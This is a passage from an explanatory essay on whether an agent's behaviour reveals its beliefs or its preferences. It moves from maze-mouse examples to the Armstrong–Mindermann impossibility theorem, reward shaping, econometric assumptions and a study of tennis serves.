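| | Cheese on the left | Cheese on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Go left | 4 | 1 |
| Go right | 1 | 4 |
| Stay put | 2 | 2 |

Staying put is better than going left if the cheese is on the right, and better than going right if the cheese is on the left. But tossing a coin between left and right is worth 2.5 on average wherever the cheese is, which is more than staying put is worth. Staying put is therefore never the best choice, even for a mouse that has no idea where the cheese is. If an edit made this mouse stand still at the fork, a new belief about where the cheese is could not explain it. A liking for standing still could, and so could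 a belief about something not in the table, such as a cat in the passage.

One half of the proof is simple. If a mixture does better than an action in every state, it does better on average under any belief. The mixture's average is a weighted average of its component actions' averages, so at least one of those actions must also do better than the original action under that belief.

For the other half, Battigalli treats the advantage of switching away from the action as the score in a game. One player picks a mixture to maximise the score, and the other picks a belief to minimise it. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, the result is the same whichever player commits first. Suppose that no mixture dominates the action. Then for every mixture there is a state in which switching to it gains nothing, so the player who picks the belief can hold the score to zero or less when the mixture is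 fixed first. By the theorem, that player can do the same when picking first, so there is a single belief under which no switch gains anything and the original action is best.

Pearce proved this for finite sets of choices, with a similar argument. Abraham Wald had found a related result in statistics in the 1940s. *Equivalence between best responses and undominated strategies* (Zimper, 2005) extended Pearce's result to many infinite sets, such as all the angles at which a mouse might set off.

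A softmax agent takes even dominated actions some of the time, so the condition limits only which action can be the most frequent. The exact frequencies impose further limits, such as the 38 per cent ceiling at the fork.

The condition also treats each choice separately, and one change in belief is less likely to match a preference edit across several choices. Suppose an edit halves the value of every corner to the mouse, with the cheese still worth 1. For a change in belief about the cheese to have the same effect, $p$ would have to rise from 0.1 to 0.225 where the corner had been worth 0.5, and to 0.475 where it had been worth 1.5. It would be odd for the mouse's estimate of where the cheese is to depend on the value of the corner. But if the mouse can also have beliefs about where the corner is, believing there is a one in four chance that the left path leads there would match the edit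 at every fork.

### Are the matching preferences too contrived?

A critic may accept the algebra but object that $r'$ isn't a legitimate preference. Under $r'$, the edited mouse supposedly values turning left, and the edited robot values pushing on a door. When people say that an agent wants something, they usually mean an outcome, such as having cheese or being in the next room, and they expect the agent to take whatever action leads there. The formula for $r'$ also contains the new beliefs and the values that result from them, so it looks like a belief edit described as a preference edit.

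There is something to this. Cao and colleagues worked out when a softmax policy fits a reward that depends only on the state the agent is in, and not on what it does there. Pick one action $a_0$ for comparison. The agent's preference for any other action over $a_0$ must then come entirely from where the two actions lead:

$$\sigma\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(a_0|s)}=\beta\sum_{s'}[p(s'|s,a)-p(s'|s,a_0)]\,v(s')$$

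The same ten state values have to satisfy this equation for every action in every state. With 10 states and 4 actions, comparing the other three actions with $a_0$ in each state gives 30 equations for 10 unknowns. For most policies, these equations have no solution. An observer who knew that the agent cared only about states would therefore usually find that no change in preferences could exactly reproduce the policy produced by a belief edit.

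Restricting preferences to outcomes doesn't always help. Suppose the mouse at the original fork still thinks the cheese is probably on the right but now dislikes cheese as much as it used to like it. Its advantage for left is 0.1 × (−1) − 0.9 × (−1) − 0.5 = 0.3. It goes left to avoid the cheese as often as a mouse that likes cheese and expects to find it on the left. The two mice behave the same way for every value of the corner. If the dislike grows in proportion to the amount of cheese, they also behave the same way for every amount, so a larger piece of cheese would not reveal the dislike, although it would reveal a taste for the left path.

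To rule out the preference explanation, the observer has to restrict preferences further. Suppose there are two identical forks in different parts of the maze, and the edit raises $p$ at only one of them. A mouse that keeps its old beliefs and values cheese equally everywhere would behave the same at both forks, so no preference of this kind can match the edit. For the same reason, the real maze network's cheese vector, which worked only near the cheese's original position, is hard to read as a preference edit.

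But preferences about actions are ordinary. Some people like carrying umbrellas, and some drivers take the coast road because they enjoy it. Rawat and Rust describe a model estimated from 110 million Google Maps trips, in which travellers trade off hills, safety and scenery against traffic and distance. They also say that rewards that depend only on the state are rare in economic applications. Assuming that rewards take this form would rule out all such preferences in people, so it seems a poor default for a neural network, whose preferences we know much less about.

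For some edits, the preference that the critic calls contrived is the simplest description. Suppose an engineer adds 1.6 to the number that the network computes for "left" just before the softmax. This has exactly the same effect as raising $v$ to 1.6, and a belief reading would need a contrived explanation involving the cheese. If the engineer instead changes the part of the network that registers where the cheese is, the belief reading is simpler. Both edits can make the mouse go left 57 per cent of the time. The critic's complaint may be a good reason to prefer one reading, but it depends on knowing how the edit works or assuming what the mouse is likely to want.

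## The impossibility of inferring values and rationality together

Every explanation of the mouse so far has assumed that it chooses sensibly, either by always taking the action it considers best or by taking better actions more often than worse ones. An observer may not be entitled to assume this. People misjudge odds, plan badly and give in to temptation, and a trained network may have failings that nobody has named. If the observer has to infer both an agent's goals and how well it pursues them, any behaviour is compatible with any goals.

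Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, and argued that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. They presented the paper in 2018 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They were concerned with machines that try to learn what people want by watching them, but the proofs apply equally to someone watching a mouse.

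### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann make things as easy as possible for the observer, who knows the states of the environment, the available actions and the true transition probabilities. The observer also knows the agent's whole policy, so watching the agent for longer would reveal nothing new. The policy picks a single action in each state, but a state can include everything that has happened to the agent so far, so the action can depend on the agent's history.

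The observer doesn't know the reward function $R$, which gives each action in each state a value between −1 and 1. Nor does the observer know the agent's *planner* $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's rationality, biases and mistakes. One planner might find the best route to any reward, while another might look only two steps ahead. An agent is a pair $(p,R)$, and the pair is *compatible* with the observed policy $\pi$ if

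$$p(R)=\pi$$

Theorem 1 has two parts:

- For every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ such that $p(R)=\pi$.
- For every planner $p$ and every policy $\pi$ that $p$ can produce, there is a reward function $R$ such that $p(R)=\pi$.

The first part holds because there is a planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward it receives. The second part only states what it means for a planner to be able to produce a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann call their proof trivial.

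A small example shows what this does to an observer. Suppose a mouse at a fork knows that the cheese is on the left and the corner is on the right, and it wants one or the other. With two possible desires and two possible turns, there are only four planners:

| Planner | If it wants cheese | If it wants the corner |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | left | right |
| Anti-rational | right | left |
| Always left | left | left |
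| Always right | right | right |

The mouse goes left. Four of the eight combinations fit this behaviour, and the mouse wants cheese in two of those. If the observer considered all eight equally likely at the start, the chance that the mouse wants cheese is still one half.

Now suppose the observer starts 70 per cent confident that the mouse is rational and gives each of the other planners 10 per cent. A mouse that wants cheese then has an 80 per cent chance of going left, and a mouse that wants the corner has a 20 per cent chance. After seeing the mouse go left, the observer should be 80 per cent confident that it wants cheese. But this confidence depends on the initial 70 per cent, which didn't come from watching the mouse. Seeing the mouse go left at the same fork another thousand times would leave the observer's confidence that it wants cheese at 80 per cent.

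Armstrong and Mindermann compare the result with David Hume's claim that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be without a further assumption.

### Three explanations that fit any policy

They give three compatible pairs that anyone can build from any policy, and call them *degenerate*. For a mouse whose policy is to turn left, the pairs are as follows.

| Pair | What the mouse wants | How it chooses |
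|---|---|---|
| $(p_\pi,\,0)$ | nothing: every action is worth 0 | it turns left whatever the rewards are |
| $(p_g,\,R_\pi)$ | to turn left: left is worth 1 and right 0 | it takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| $(-p_g,\,-R_\pi)$ | not to turn left: left is worth −1 and right 0 | it takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

Here $p_g$ is the *greedy* planner, which considers only the next action, and $R_\pi$ is the earlier reward, which is 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else. A minus sign in front of a planner means it treats every reward as its opposite, so $-p(R)=p(-R)$. In the anti-greedy pair the two minus signs cancel, so the mouse turns left.

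Someone who wanted to help this mouse would do something different in each case. The indifferent mouse needs no help, the greedy mouse would like more left turns, and the anti-greedy mouse would be better off if somebody blocked the left path.

Negating both the planner and the reward in any compatible pair, including a sensible one, gives another pair that produces the same behaviour. For example, a mouse that likes cheese and finds good routes to it behaves exactly like a mouse that hates cheese and is very good at acting against its own preferences.

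### The cost of acting on the wrong reward

An assistant that has inferred the wrong values may do harm by promoting them. *Regret* measures the harm as the reward lost by following a policy instead of the best one:

$$\text{Reg}(\pi,R)=V^*_R-V^\pi_R$$

$V^*_R$ is the most reward that any policy can expect, and $V^\pi_R$ is what $\pi$ can expect. If the assistant knows nothing about the reward function, no policy can guarantee less than half the greatest possible regret:

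$$\max_R \text{Reg}(\pi,R)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\max_{\pi',R}\text{Reg}(\pi',R)$$

Armstrong and Mindermann took this bound from Tom Everitt and colleagues, who had proved it in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) for agents whose reward signal may be wrong in unknown ways. The proof uses the reward function with the widest gap between the best possible total, $M$, and the worst, $m$. If this is the true reward and the assistant's policy earns $V$, its regret is $M-V$. If the true reward is the negative of this function, the best possible total is $-m$ and the same policy earns $-V$, so its regret is $V-m$. The two regrets add up to $M-m$, so at least one of them is half of that or more.

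Suppose an assistant must open one of two doors for a mouse without knowing which room the mouse prefers. The mouse values one room at 1 and the other at −1. An assistant that picks the left door loses 2 if the mouse prefers the right room. An assistant that tosses a coin loses 1 on average whichever room the mouse prefers, and no other rule does better in the worst case. The bound doesn't measure how likely the worst case is.

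### Why a preference for simplicity may not help

Any set of data fits infinitely many theories, and scientists usually deal with this by preferring the simple ones. More surprisingly, Armstrong and Mindermann claim that simplicity doesn't rule out even some explanations that sound needlessly complicated, such as that a mouse hates turning left and always does what it hates.

They measure it by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given thing. A million repetitions of the word "left" have low complexity because one line of code can print them, whereas almost certainly no short program can print the record of a million coin tosses. The length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent one in which the single character 0 stands for their favourite explanation of the mouse. The complexities in two languages differ by at most the length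 of a program that translates between them, but for some pairs of languages that program can be arbitrarily long.

The argument starts from the simplest compatible pair. Applying its planner to its reward gives the policy, so adding a few lines to a program for the pair makes it a program for the policy. A few more lines turn the policy into a degenerate pair. For the indifferent mouse, these lines define a reward of zero and a planner that ignores its input. For the greedy mouse, they define a search for the highest immediate reward and a reward function that returns 1 when an action matches the policy. The anti-greedy mouse needs the same lines as the greedy mouse, plus two minus signs. So no degenerate pair is more than a few lines longer than the simplest compatible pair.

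"A few lines" is vague, so Armstrong and Mindermann define a *c-reasonable* language. There are four conversions, which turn a compatible pair into one of the three degenerate pairs or into its own double negation, $(-p,-R)$. A language $L$ is c-reasonable if none of them ever adds more than $c$ to the complexity $K_L$:

$$K_L(F_i(p,R))-K_L(p,R)\le c$$

Here $F_1$ to $F_4$ are the conversions. Proposition 7 states that in such a language the degenerate pairs are within $c$ of the simplest compatible pair, because the simplest pair can be converted into each of them. Proposition 8 states that any pair and its double negation are within $c$ of each other, because applying the double negation again returns the original pair. The paper gives no value for $c$ and calls a language reasonable if its $c$ seems low enough.

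The size of $c$ matters a great deal because the standard simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for every extra bit in its shortest program. An explanation 20 bits longer is about a million times less likely, and 20 bits is less than three characters of ordinary text. A degenerate pair could be only slightly longer than the simplest pair and still have a negligible probability, so Occam's razor might well find the true pair if it were the simplest.

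The double negation is harder to dismiss this way, because it isn't clear which version needs the extra minus signs. Much optimisation software minimises a loss instead of maximising a reward. In a language built around minimising, the shortest description of a mouse that likes cheese might pair a planner that seeks the lowest score with a function that scores cheese at −1. An observer who read that function as the mouse's reward would conclude that the mouse hates cheese.

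### Is the true explanation more complicated?

The degenerate pairs mislead an observer who follows the simplicity prior only if the true pair is more complicated than they are. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, at least for people. They can't prove this because it concerns "reasonable" pairs, meaning those that agree with human judgements about rationality, and nobody has formally defined these. They note that a definition would probably solve the original problem.

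Their main argument is that a reasonable pair contains much more information than a degenerate one. Anyone who had a reasonable pair could calculate how far a person falls short of their own best interests in every situation. The results would include many odd details. In an experiment on *anchoring*, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair has to capture such details. For the degenerate pairs, the same calculation gives zero everywhere for the indifferent and greedy agents and a loss of 1 at every step for the anti-greedy one.

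They also argue that judgements of rationality depend on who makes them. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In an experiment on the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choices between gambles, people disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer values from behaviour, without success.

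A critic replied in 2019 that these arguments show only that the true pair is complicated, as any explanation of human behaviour will be, because the behaviour comes from a messy brain in a varied world. The conjecture requires the true pair to be more complicated than the shortest program for the policy, but that program might apply the person's real planner to their real reward. Every degenerate pair would then contain the true pair plus a little extra code, making it slightly longer than the true pair.

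Armstrong answered that the true pair of planner and reward yields a person's biases as well as their policy. The pair must therefore be more complex than the policy alone, unless some simple rule extracts the biases from the policy, and nobody has found such a rule. But if the shortest program for the policy already contains the planner and the reward, extracting the biases takes hardly any extra code. Nobody has found the shortest program for a human policy either, so the failure to find a simple rule is only weak evidence that none exists.

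The critic also thought that the argument would prove too much. Physicists explain events by laws and starting conditions, and they could instead suppose that the starting conditions are empty and the only law is that everything happens exactly as it does. Yet few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics. This comparison is less convincing, because a physicist who only wants to predict events can do so with the wrong split between laws and starting conditions, but an assistant with the wrong split between planner and reward will pursue the wrong reward. Physicists need the right split to say what would have happened under other starting conditions, but they can often set up those conditions and observe the result, whereas nobody knows how to change a person's reward function without changing their planner.

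The 2018 conference, then called NIPS, published three reviews of the paper, two of which raised doubts. One reviewer complained that the paper made strong claims without experiments on people, and said that existing methods perform well enough in practice even though they may not recover the true reward. Another objected that Everitt and colleagues had already proved the regret bound. The same reviewer said that the constant might be so large that being "among the simplest" meant very little, and that the draft had assumed without justification that human biases remain complex once the policy is known. The authors' response persuaded the reviewer on that last point, but not that the bound was new.

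Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann considered penalising slow programs, but the indifferent planner runs about as fast as the policy. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward would favour the degenerate pairs, because each has a very simple planner or a very simple reward. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but not a mixture in which the mouse is indifferent in half of the maze and greedy in the other. Machine learning engineers use various penalties, known as regularisation, to discourage complicated models. Rohin Shah wrote in his introduction to an earlier forum post by Armstrong that the proof doesn't clearly extend to all of these, though he thought it suggested that they would fail too.

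### What the theorem implies about edits

Suppose a pair $(p,R)$ explains the mouse's policy before an edit, and the edit changes that policy to $\pi'$. By Theorem 1, there is a planner $p'$ for which $p'(R)=\pi'$, so the edit may have changed only the planner. If there is also a reward $R'$ for which $p(R')=\pi'$, the edit may instead have changed only the reward.

A fully rational planner can produce any policy when given the matching $R_\pi$. With a less capable planner, a change in rewards sometimes can't explain the new policy. If the old planner always turned left at the first fork whatever the rewards, and the edited mouse turns right there, the edit must have changed the planner.

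Armstrong's earlier post describes a very simple agent that keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, then keeps pressing a different button until the outsider presses the switch again. The agent may always want to press the first button, with the switch overriding its wishes as coercive brain surgery might. It may always want to press the second button, with the switch freeing it from some constraint. Or it may be perfectly rational, with the switch changing which button it enjoys pressing. Armstrong supposes that we know the agent's full algorithm, which is just the rule for when it presses each button, and all three explanations still fit.

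The theorem doesn't show that a belief edit can explain every change, because beliefs are only part of the planner. The planner also includes how far ahead the agent looks, the mistakes it makes and its rule for choosing actions. An edit that made the mouse plan only two steps ahead would make it ignore distant cheese, even though it still knew where the cheese was and still wanted it.

To isolate the beliefs, the observer has to split the planner further:

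$$p(R)=D(b,R)$$

Here $b$ stands for the agent's beliefs and $D$ for the rest of the planner, which turns beliefs and rewards into actions. A belief edit replaces $b$ with some $b'$ and leaves $D$ and $R$ unchanged. Theorem 1 guarantees that some planner fits, but not that it has the form $D(b',\cdot)$, and the planner in its proof often doesn't. That planner would turn left even if the only reward in the maze were for turning right at that fork. An agent that takes the action it considers best would turn right, whatever it believed about the maze.

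This is why the limits found for belief edits don't apply to planner edits. At the fork with the more valuable corner, no belief about the cheese could make left the better choice, but a planner that always turns left would go left anyway. To call an edit a belief edit, an observer therefore has to know or assume that the agent still reasons as it did before.

Simplicity may not settle whether an edit changed beliefs or preferences either. The shortest description of an edited maze network could well be the old network with one activation fixed at 5.5. This specifies the new policy without assigning the mouse any beliefs or rewards.

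### Why watching the agent elsewhere is not enough

Watching the agent in more environments can remove much of the ambiguity about its reward if the observer knows that the agent always takes the best action, but it doesn't help if the planner could be anything. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) treats the planner as a function of both the environment and the reward. Such a function can be a list of what the agent does in each environment, regardless of the reward, so observing more environments only adds entries to the list.

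The list seems implausible, since we expect an agent to reason in much the same way from one maze to the next. Shah and colleagues therefore also consider a simple planner that stays the same in all similar environments. This excludes many strange explanations, but not double negation. A mouse that likes cheese and takes the best route will go to the cheese in every maze, and so will a mouse that dislikes cheese and takes the worst route by its own standards. To exclude the second mouse, Shah and colleagues have to assume that the agent is close to optimal, or that they already know what it wants in some of the environments.

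Similar results have appeared since for other kinds of data. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) deals with people who compare pairs of options, as they do when they rate a language model's answers. It allows each choice to depend on three things: the difference in value between the options, how much attention the person pays to that difference, and a default pull towards one option. If $q$ is the probability of choosing the first option, then

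$$\log\frac{q}{1-q}=\beta\,(v_1-v_2)+\eta$$

In this model $\beta$ is attention, not the discount factor, and $\eta$ is the default. Suppose someone chooses the first answer 73 per cent of the time, which makes the left-hand side 1. They may value it 1 unit more than the other answer and have no default, or value it 1 unit less and have a default of 2 in its favour. The paper proves that for any values and any amounts of attention, some set of defaults fits the data perfectly, so more comparisons of the same kind cannot reveal the values. If the observer can assume there are no defaults, the choices show which answer the person values more, but not by how much.

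*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) considers a system that has a record of a person's life, however long, and must name the action that person would prefer. If two possible worlds would produce exactly the same record but the person prefers a different action in each, the system cannot tell which world it is in, so it has the same chance of naming a given action in both. Its chances of naming the two preferred actions add up to at most 1, so in one of the worlds it is wrong at least half the time. The paper adds that reliable statements of preference, interventions or a good reason to exclude one of the worlds could settle which world the system is in.

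Other researchers accept the impossibility result and supply the missing information themselves. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a model to infer rewards from behaviour, using examples of behaviour labelled with the rewards behind them. The model can handle very irrational behaviour as long as new behaviour comes from the same source as the examples, but someone has to know the rewards behind the examples in order to label them.

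### Normative assumptions

People often agree when they judge each other's desires and mistakes. Since the impossibility result applies to people as well as machines, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. They call these *normative assumptions*. Such an assumption may be about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The forum post *Normative assumptions* defines them as assumptions that distinguish between planner-reward pairs that produce the same policy.

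One normative assumption is that people's regrets are accurate. If a man stays up until three watching television and says the next day that he shouldn't have, an observer who makes this assumption can treat the late night as a mistake. Without it, the remark is only another piece of behaviour that the observer has to explain.

Others are about what ought to be irrelevant to a choice. The post imagines customers who offer more for a product after hearing a high random number, after the seller compliments them, or after the seller compliments them in an exchange broadcast to the world. Armstrong would call the effect of the random number a bias, the effect of the public compliment perfectly rational, and the effect of the private compliment something in between. The payments don't justify these distinctions, since the customers pay more in all three cases. The distinctions come from a view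 about what people care about, and someone who enjoyed anchoring on random numbers would be paying extra for something they value.

It is unclear how many such assumptions an observer needs. Under Armstrong's earlier post, a commenter argued that a few obvious ones would do. For example, the commenter had used a knife that morning to make a sandwich, which should rule out any reward function that favoured self-stabbing. Armstrong agreed that any particular reward function is easy to rule out, but he thought a huge number of wrong ones would remain. Anyone who ruled out all of them, he argued, would in effect have written the right one by hand. The commenter wanted evidence that a reasonable set of examples wouldn't be enough, but neither of them had tested this.

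Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate one possible approach in an appendix, using a game of poker. Alice has a full house, kings over tens, and must decide whether to call Bob's bet or fold. Of the 990 hands Bob could hold, only one, a pair of tens, would beat her. But Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and be judging by the cards, in which case she expects to win. Or she may be in love with Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win a large pot, in which case she is judging by his confidence and calls because she expects to lose.

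Alice calls under both explanations, though they give her opposite beliefs about who will win and opposite preferences about who should. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking at how she reached her decision, and they write out two short programs. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates that chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Anyone who found the first program in Alice's head would say that she wanted the money.

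In practice we could also watch what she does when she knows Bob's hand, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we already make many normative assumptions when we interpret other people's behaviour. Reading her program also requires us to assume that a variable called "chance of winning" contains what its name suggests, and the corresponding parts of a brain have no names.

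## Assuming rationality, true beliefs or known rewards

For decades, economists have estimated people's preferences from their choices, knowing that choices alone can't reveal them. They state assumptions, argue that these are reasonable, and see which preferences fit the choices under those assumptions. They call this structural econometrics and use it to forecast what people will do when conditions change. Inverse reinforcement learning works in much the same way. Rawat and Rust conclude that both fields need strong assumptions about rewards and beliefs, and that these assumptions are hard to verify.

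### From 401 unknowns to 30

The small problem with 10 states and 4 actions had 401 unknowns, but the policy supplied only 30 numbers. The usual assumptions, added one at a time, close this gap.

| Assumption added | Unknowns left |
|---|---|
| The agent chooses by softmax, with a known $\sigma$ | 401 |
| Its beliefs match the true probabilities | 41 |
| The observer knows its discount factor | 40 |
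| The observer knows the reward of one action in each state | 30 |

Softmax lets the observer convert the frequencies of actions into differences in $Q$, though it removes no unknowns. In the economists' version, the part of the reward that the observer can't see must follow a particular distribution and vary independently from one choice to the next. Rawat and Rust call both conditions restrictive and say that economists adopt them largely to make the computation manageable. A commuter who takes the bus all week because her bicycle has a flat tyre violates the second condition, and an observer who assumed independence could wrongly infer that she prefers buses. Rawat and Rust also doubt that people optimise perfectly, since the computer program AlphaZero beats all of them at chess.

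Assuming rational expectations removes the most unknowns, because the observer can estimate the true probabilities from data and attribute them to the agent. If the agent's beliefs are false, the observer's estimate of the reward will be wrong. The woman who carries her umbrella on 98 per cent of mornings does so because she puts the chance of rain at 0.6. If the true chance is 0.1 and the observer knows that carrying the umbrella lowers her reward by 2 units, the observer can explain the advantage of 4 only by concluding that a soaking lowers her reward by 60, when it lowers it by 10. Some methods work directly from records of what followed each action, without estimating the probabilities, but Rawat and Rust point out that these methods still implicitly assume rational expectations.

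Researchers often assume a discount factor. Rawat and Rust cite proofs that data can sometimes determine it, for example under rational expectations with certain restrictions on rewards, or when the observer sees experts with different planning horizons. Over long delays, a small error in the discount factor can greatly change the inferred rewards. If a mouse with a discount factor of 0.99 is indifferent between a crumb now and a piece of cheese 50 steps away, the cheese is worth 1.7 crumbs to it. An observer who assumed 0.97 would infer that it was worth 4.6.

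An *anchor action* is an action whose reward the observer knows. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people who read serial fiction online, in which the anchor action was to stop reading, which the researchers assumed was worth zero. Suppose a reader continues 80 per cent of the time, all the episodes are alike, and $\sigma$ is 1. Then the $Q$ of reading on is $\log(0.8/0.2)=1.39$, and the value of having the choice is $\log(e^{1.39}+e^{0})=1.61$. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward for one episode is 1.39 − 0.9 × 1.61 = −0.06. The reader slightly dislikes the average episode but continues because she may be in the mood for the next one.

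If she has another book waiting and stopping is worth 1 to her, the same calculation gives a reward of +0.04, so she slightly likes the average episode. Both answers fit her behaviour perfectly. Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong anchor gives the wrong rewards and may give wrong predictions about new conditions, even though the existing data show no sign of a problem.

The observer can also replace the anchors with a reward that has only a few parameters. If the observer assumes that drivers care only about time and hills, two unknown parameters have to fit 30 numbers from the policy. Two parameters usually can't reproduce 30 arbitrary numbers, so a poor fit could show that the assumption is false. But the test can miss something else that drivers care about. If the hilly roads are also the pretty ones, a model that leaves out scenery may fit well and lead the observer to conclude wrongly that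 drivers enjoy hills.

The best defence of these assumptions is a successful prediction. Rawat and Rust give two examples in which researchers estimated a model on the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treatment group would behave. Each result supports the assumptions taken together, for the particular change tested, but the errors from two wrong assumptions might still have cancelled out.

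### What stays open when beliefs are known

Without anchors, an observer who knows the agent's beliefs and discount factor still can't tell whether its reward includes the deposits described earlier. Computer scientists call these deposits *potential-based reward shaping*, from work on training agents in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999).

Engineers often add rewards to guide a learner towards a distant goal, and this can go wrong. Suppose a mouse gets 3 for reaching the cheese, and its trainer adds 1 for every step towards it. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking straight in from two steps away is worth 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. Stepping forwards and backwards for ever is worth 5.3, so the mouse never eats. Ng and colleagues traced well-known failures of this kind to bonuses that lack the form

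$$F(s,s')=\beta\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where $\Phi$, the *potential*, can be any function of the state. A bonus of this form charges the mouse for stepping back. Ng and colleagues proved that it never changes which policies are best, and that any other bonus might, unless the trainer knows more about the environment. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues later worked out every change to the reward that preserves the best policies in a given task, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022).

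Watching an agent while it learns doesn't necessarily help. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares two learners that revise their estimates of $Q$ after every step. One receives the shaping bonus. The other receives no bonus but starts with estimates that are higher by $\Phi(s)$. When the first learner moves from $s$ to $s'$ after action $a$, it changes its estimate in proportion to

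$$r+\beta\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)+\beta\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)$$

The second learner's estimates are $Q(s,a)+\Phi(s)$. Putting these into the ordinary rule, without the bonus, gives the same expression. The two learners make the same revisions, so their estimates always differ by $\Phi(s)$. Since $\Phi(s)$ is the same for every action in a state, it doesn't affect the choice under softmax or when the learner takes the action with the highest estimate. One learner has different rewards and the other has different initial expectations, but nobody could tell from their behaviour which is which, even during training.

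### Tennis players who want to win

An observer who knows the reward can drop the assumption of rational expectations and estimate the agent's beliefs. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) does this for elite tennis players, who presumably want to win.

In a tennis service game, one player serves until somebody has at least four points and a lead of two. Anderson and colleagues gave the server a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. They modelled each serve as a choice between the receiver's left, right and body. They used a crowdsourced record of professional matches and concentrated on ten pairings of six players who had all been ranked first in the world.

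The server needs beliefs about how likely a serve in each direction is to land in, and how likely he is to win the rally if it does. These chances can depend on the score, on whether it is a first or second serve, and on the directions of the last two first serves. Estimating them separately for all 298 situations would require 1,788 probabilities for each pairing, far too many to estimate from the data, so Anderson and colleagues reduced them to 32 parameters.

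They first estimated the true probabilities from what happened after each serve and calculated the best serve directions. These would raise Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Djokovic from 71 to 91.5 per cent, provided that Djokovic didn't adapt. In tennis, a small gain per point produces a larger gain per game, so a player who wins 55 rather than 50 per cent of points wins about 62 per cent of games.

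Next, they asked which beliefs would make the players' choices sensible. The answer depends on what a server is trying to maximise, so they compared three models, in which he maximises his chance of winning the whole game, the current point or the current serve. Each model has 33 parameters, the 32 for beliefs and one for the randomness of his choices. The whole-game model nearly always fitted badly, because it required the servers to be too pessimistic. The single-serve model also usually failed, because players serve differently when they still have a second serve. The point-by-point model fitted best in most pairings, and under the beliefs it implies, players would have gained almost nothing by planning further ahead. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the players optimise well but have false beliefs about their own and their opponents' strengths.

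Federer's first serves to Nadal show how the model infers beliefs from choices. He sent 46 per cent to the right and 10 per cent to the body. The estimated randomness parameter, which corresponds to $\sigma$, is 0.0055. This implies that he thinks a serve to the right is more likely to win him the point than a serve to the body by roughly 0.0055 × log(46/10) = 0.008, or less than one percentage point. The frequencies alone would give only the ratio of this gap to the randomness parameter, so the results of the serves are needed to set the scale.

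This makes the evidence for false beliefs less direct than it first appears. Anderson and colleagues fitted each model to the serve directions and results together, so one set of probabilities had to explain both. For Federer serving to Nadal, the point-by-point model fits about as well as an unrestricted model with 44 parameters ($p=0.57$), so by that test alone his beliefs could have been accurate. The stronger evidence is that servers who acted on the estimated probabilities point by point would win significantly more games than the real players do, even after allowing for errors in the estimates.

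Most earlier studies, including one of nearly 500,000 serves, had found that the directions players choose are about equally successful. Anderson and colleagues rejected equal success for nine of their ten pairings when they allowed for the effect of previous serves, but for only two when they didn't. They couldn't detect any effect of previous serves on the results in eight of the ten pairings, and suggest that receivers may cancel out the effect by shifting position.

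The assumed reward may also be wrong. A server may occasionally pick an inferior direction to keep his opponent guessing in later games, and the model would attribute this to a mistaken belief. But Anderson and colleagues found that less predictable strategies would still beat the players' own. They also assumed that players choose where the ball goes, but a serve to the body may have been a badly struck serve to the right. *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve* (2026), an experiment with college players, separates where players aim from where the ball lands by averaging the value of each landing place over the scatter of serves aimed at a given spot.

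### Estimating mistakes and rewards together

Outside games, observers rarely know the reward, so several researchers have tried to infer mistakes and preferences at the same time. One example is *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015). Suppose a man buys a cake whenever he passes the bakery, but usually takes a longer way home that avoids it. This could mean that he is consistent and likes both cakes and the longer route, or that he is prone to temptation and wants to stop eating cakes. The second explanation seems better, but an observer can infer it only if they already consider temptation a possible mistake.

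*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) considers people who are mistaken about the effects of their actions. A person steering an unfamiliar boat may overshoot a buoy because she thinks the boat turns faster than it does. An observer who assumed she knew how the boat handled would conclude that she wanted to go past the buoy. An observer who has watched her steer towards marked targets can infer from the overshoots what she believes about the boat, then use those beliefs to infer where she wants to go when the target is unknown. But this works only if she has the same beliefs in both tasks and was in fact steering for the marked targets. Shah and colleagues needed similar assumptions when they tried in 2019 to learn people's biases without listing them in advance.

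Later work suggests that an agent's mistakes can also help an observer infer its preferences. In an example from *Human irrationality*, there is a hole near two rewards. A rational agent avoids the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so an observer can't infer anything about their values from its route. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. Its false belief makes its preferences easier to infer, as long as the observer knows about the optimism.

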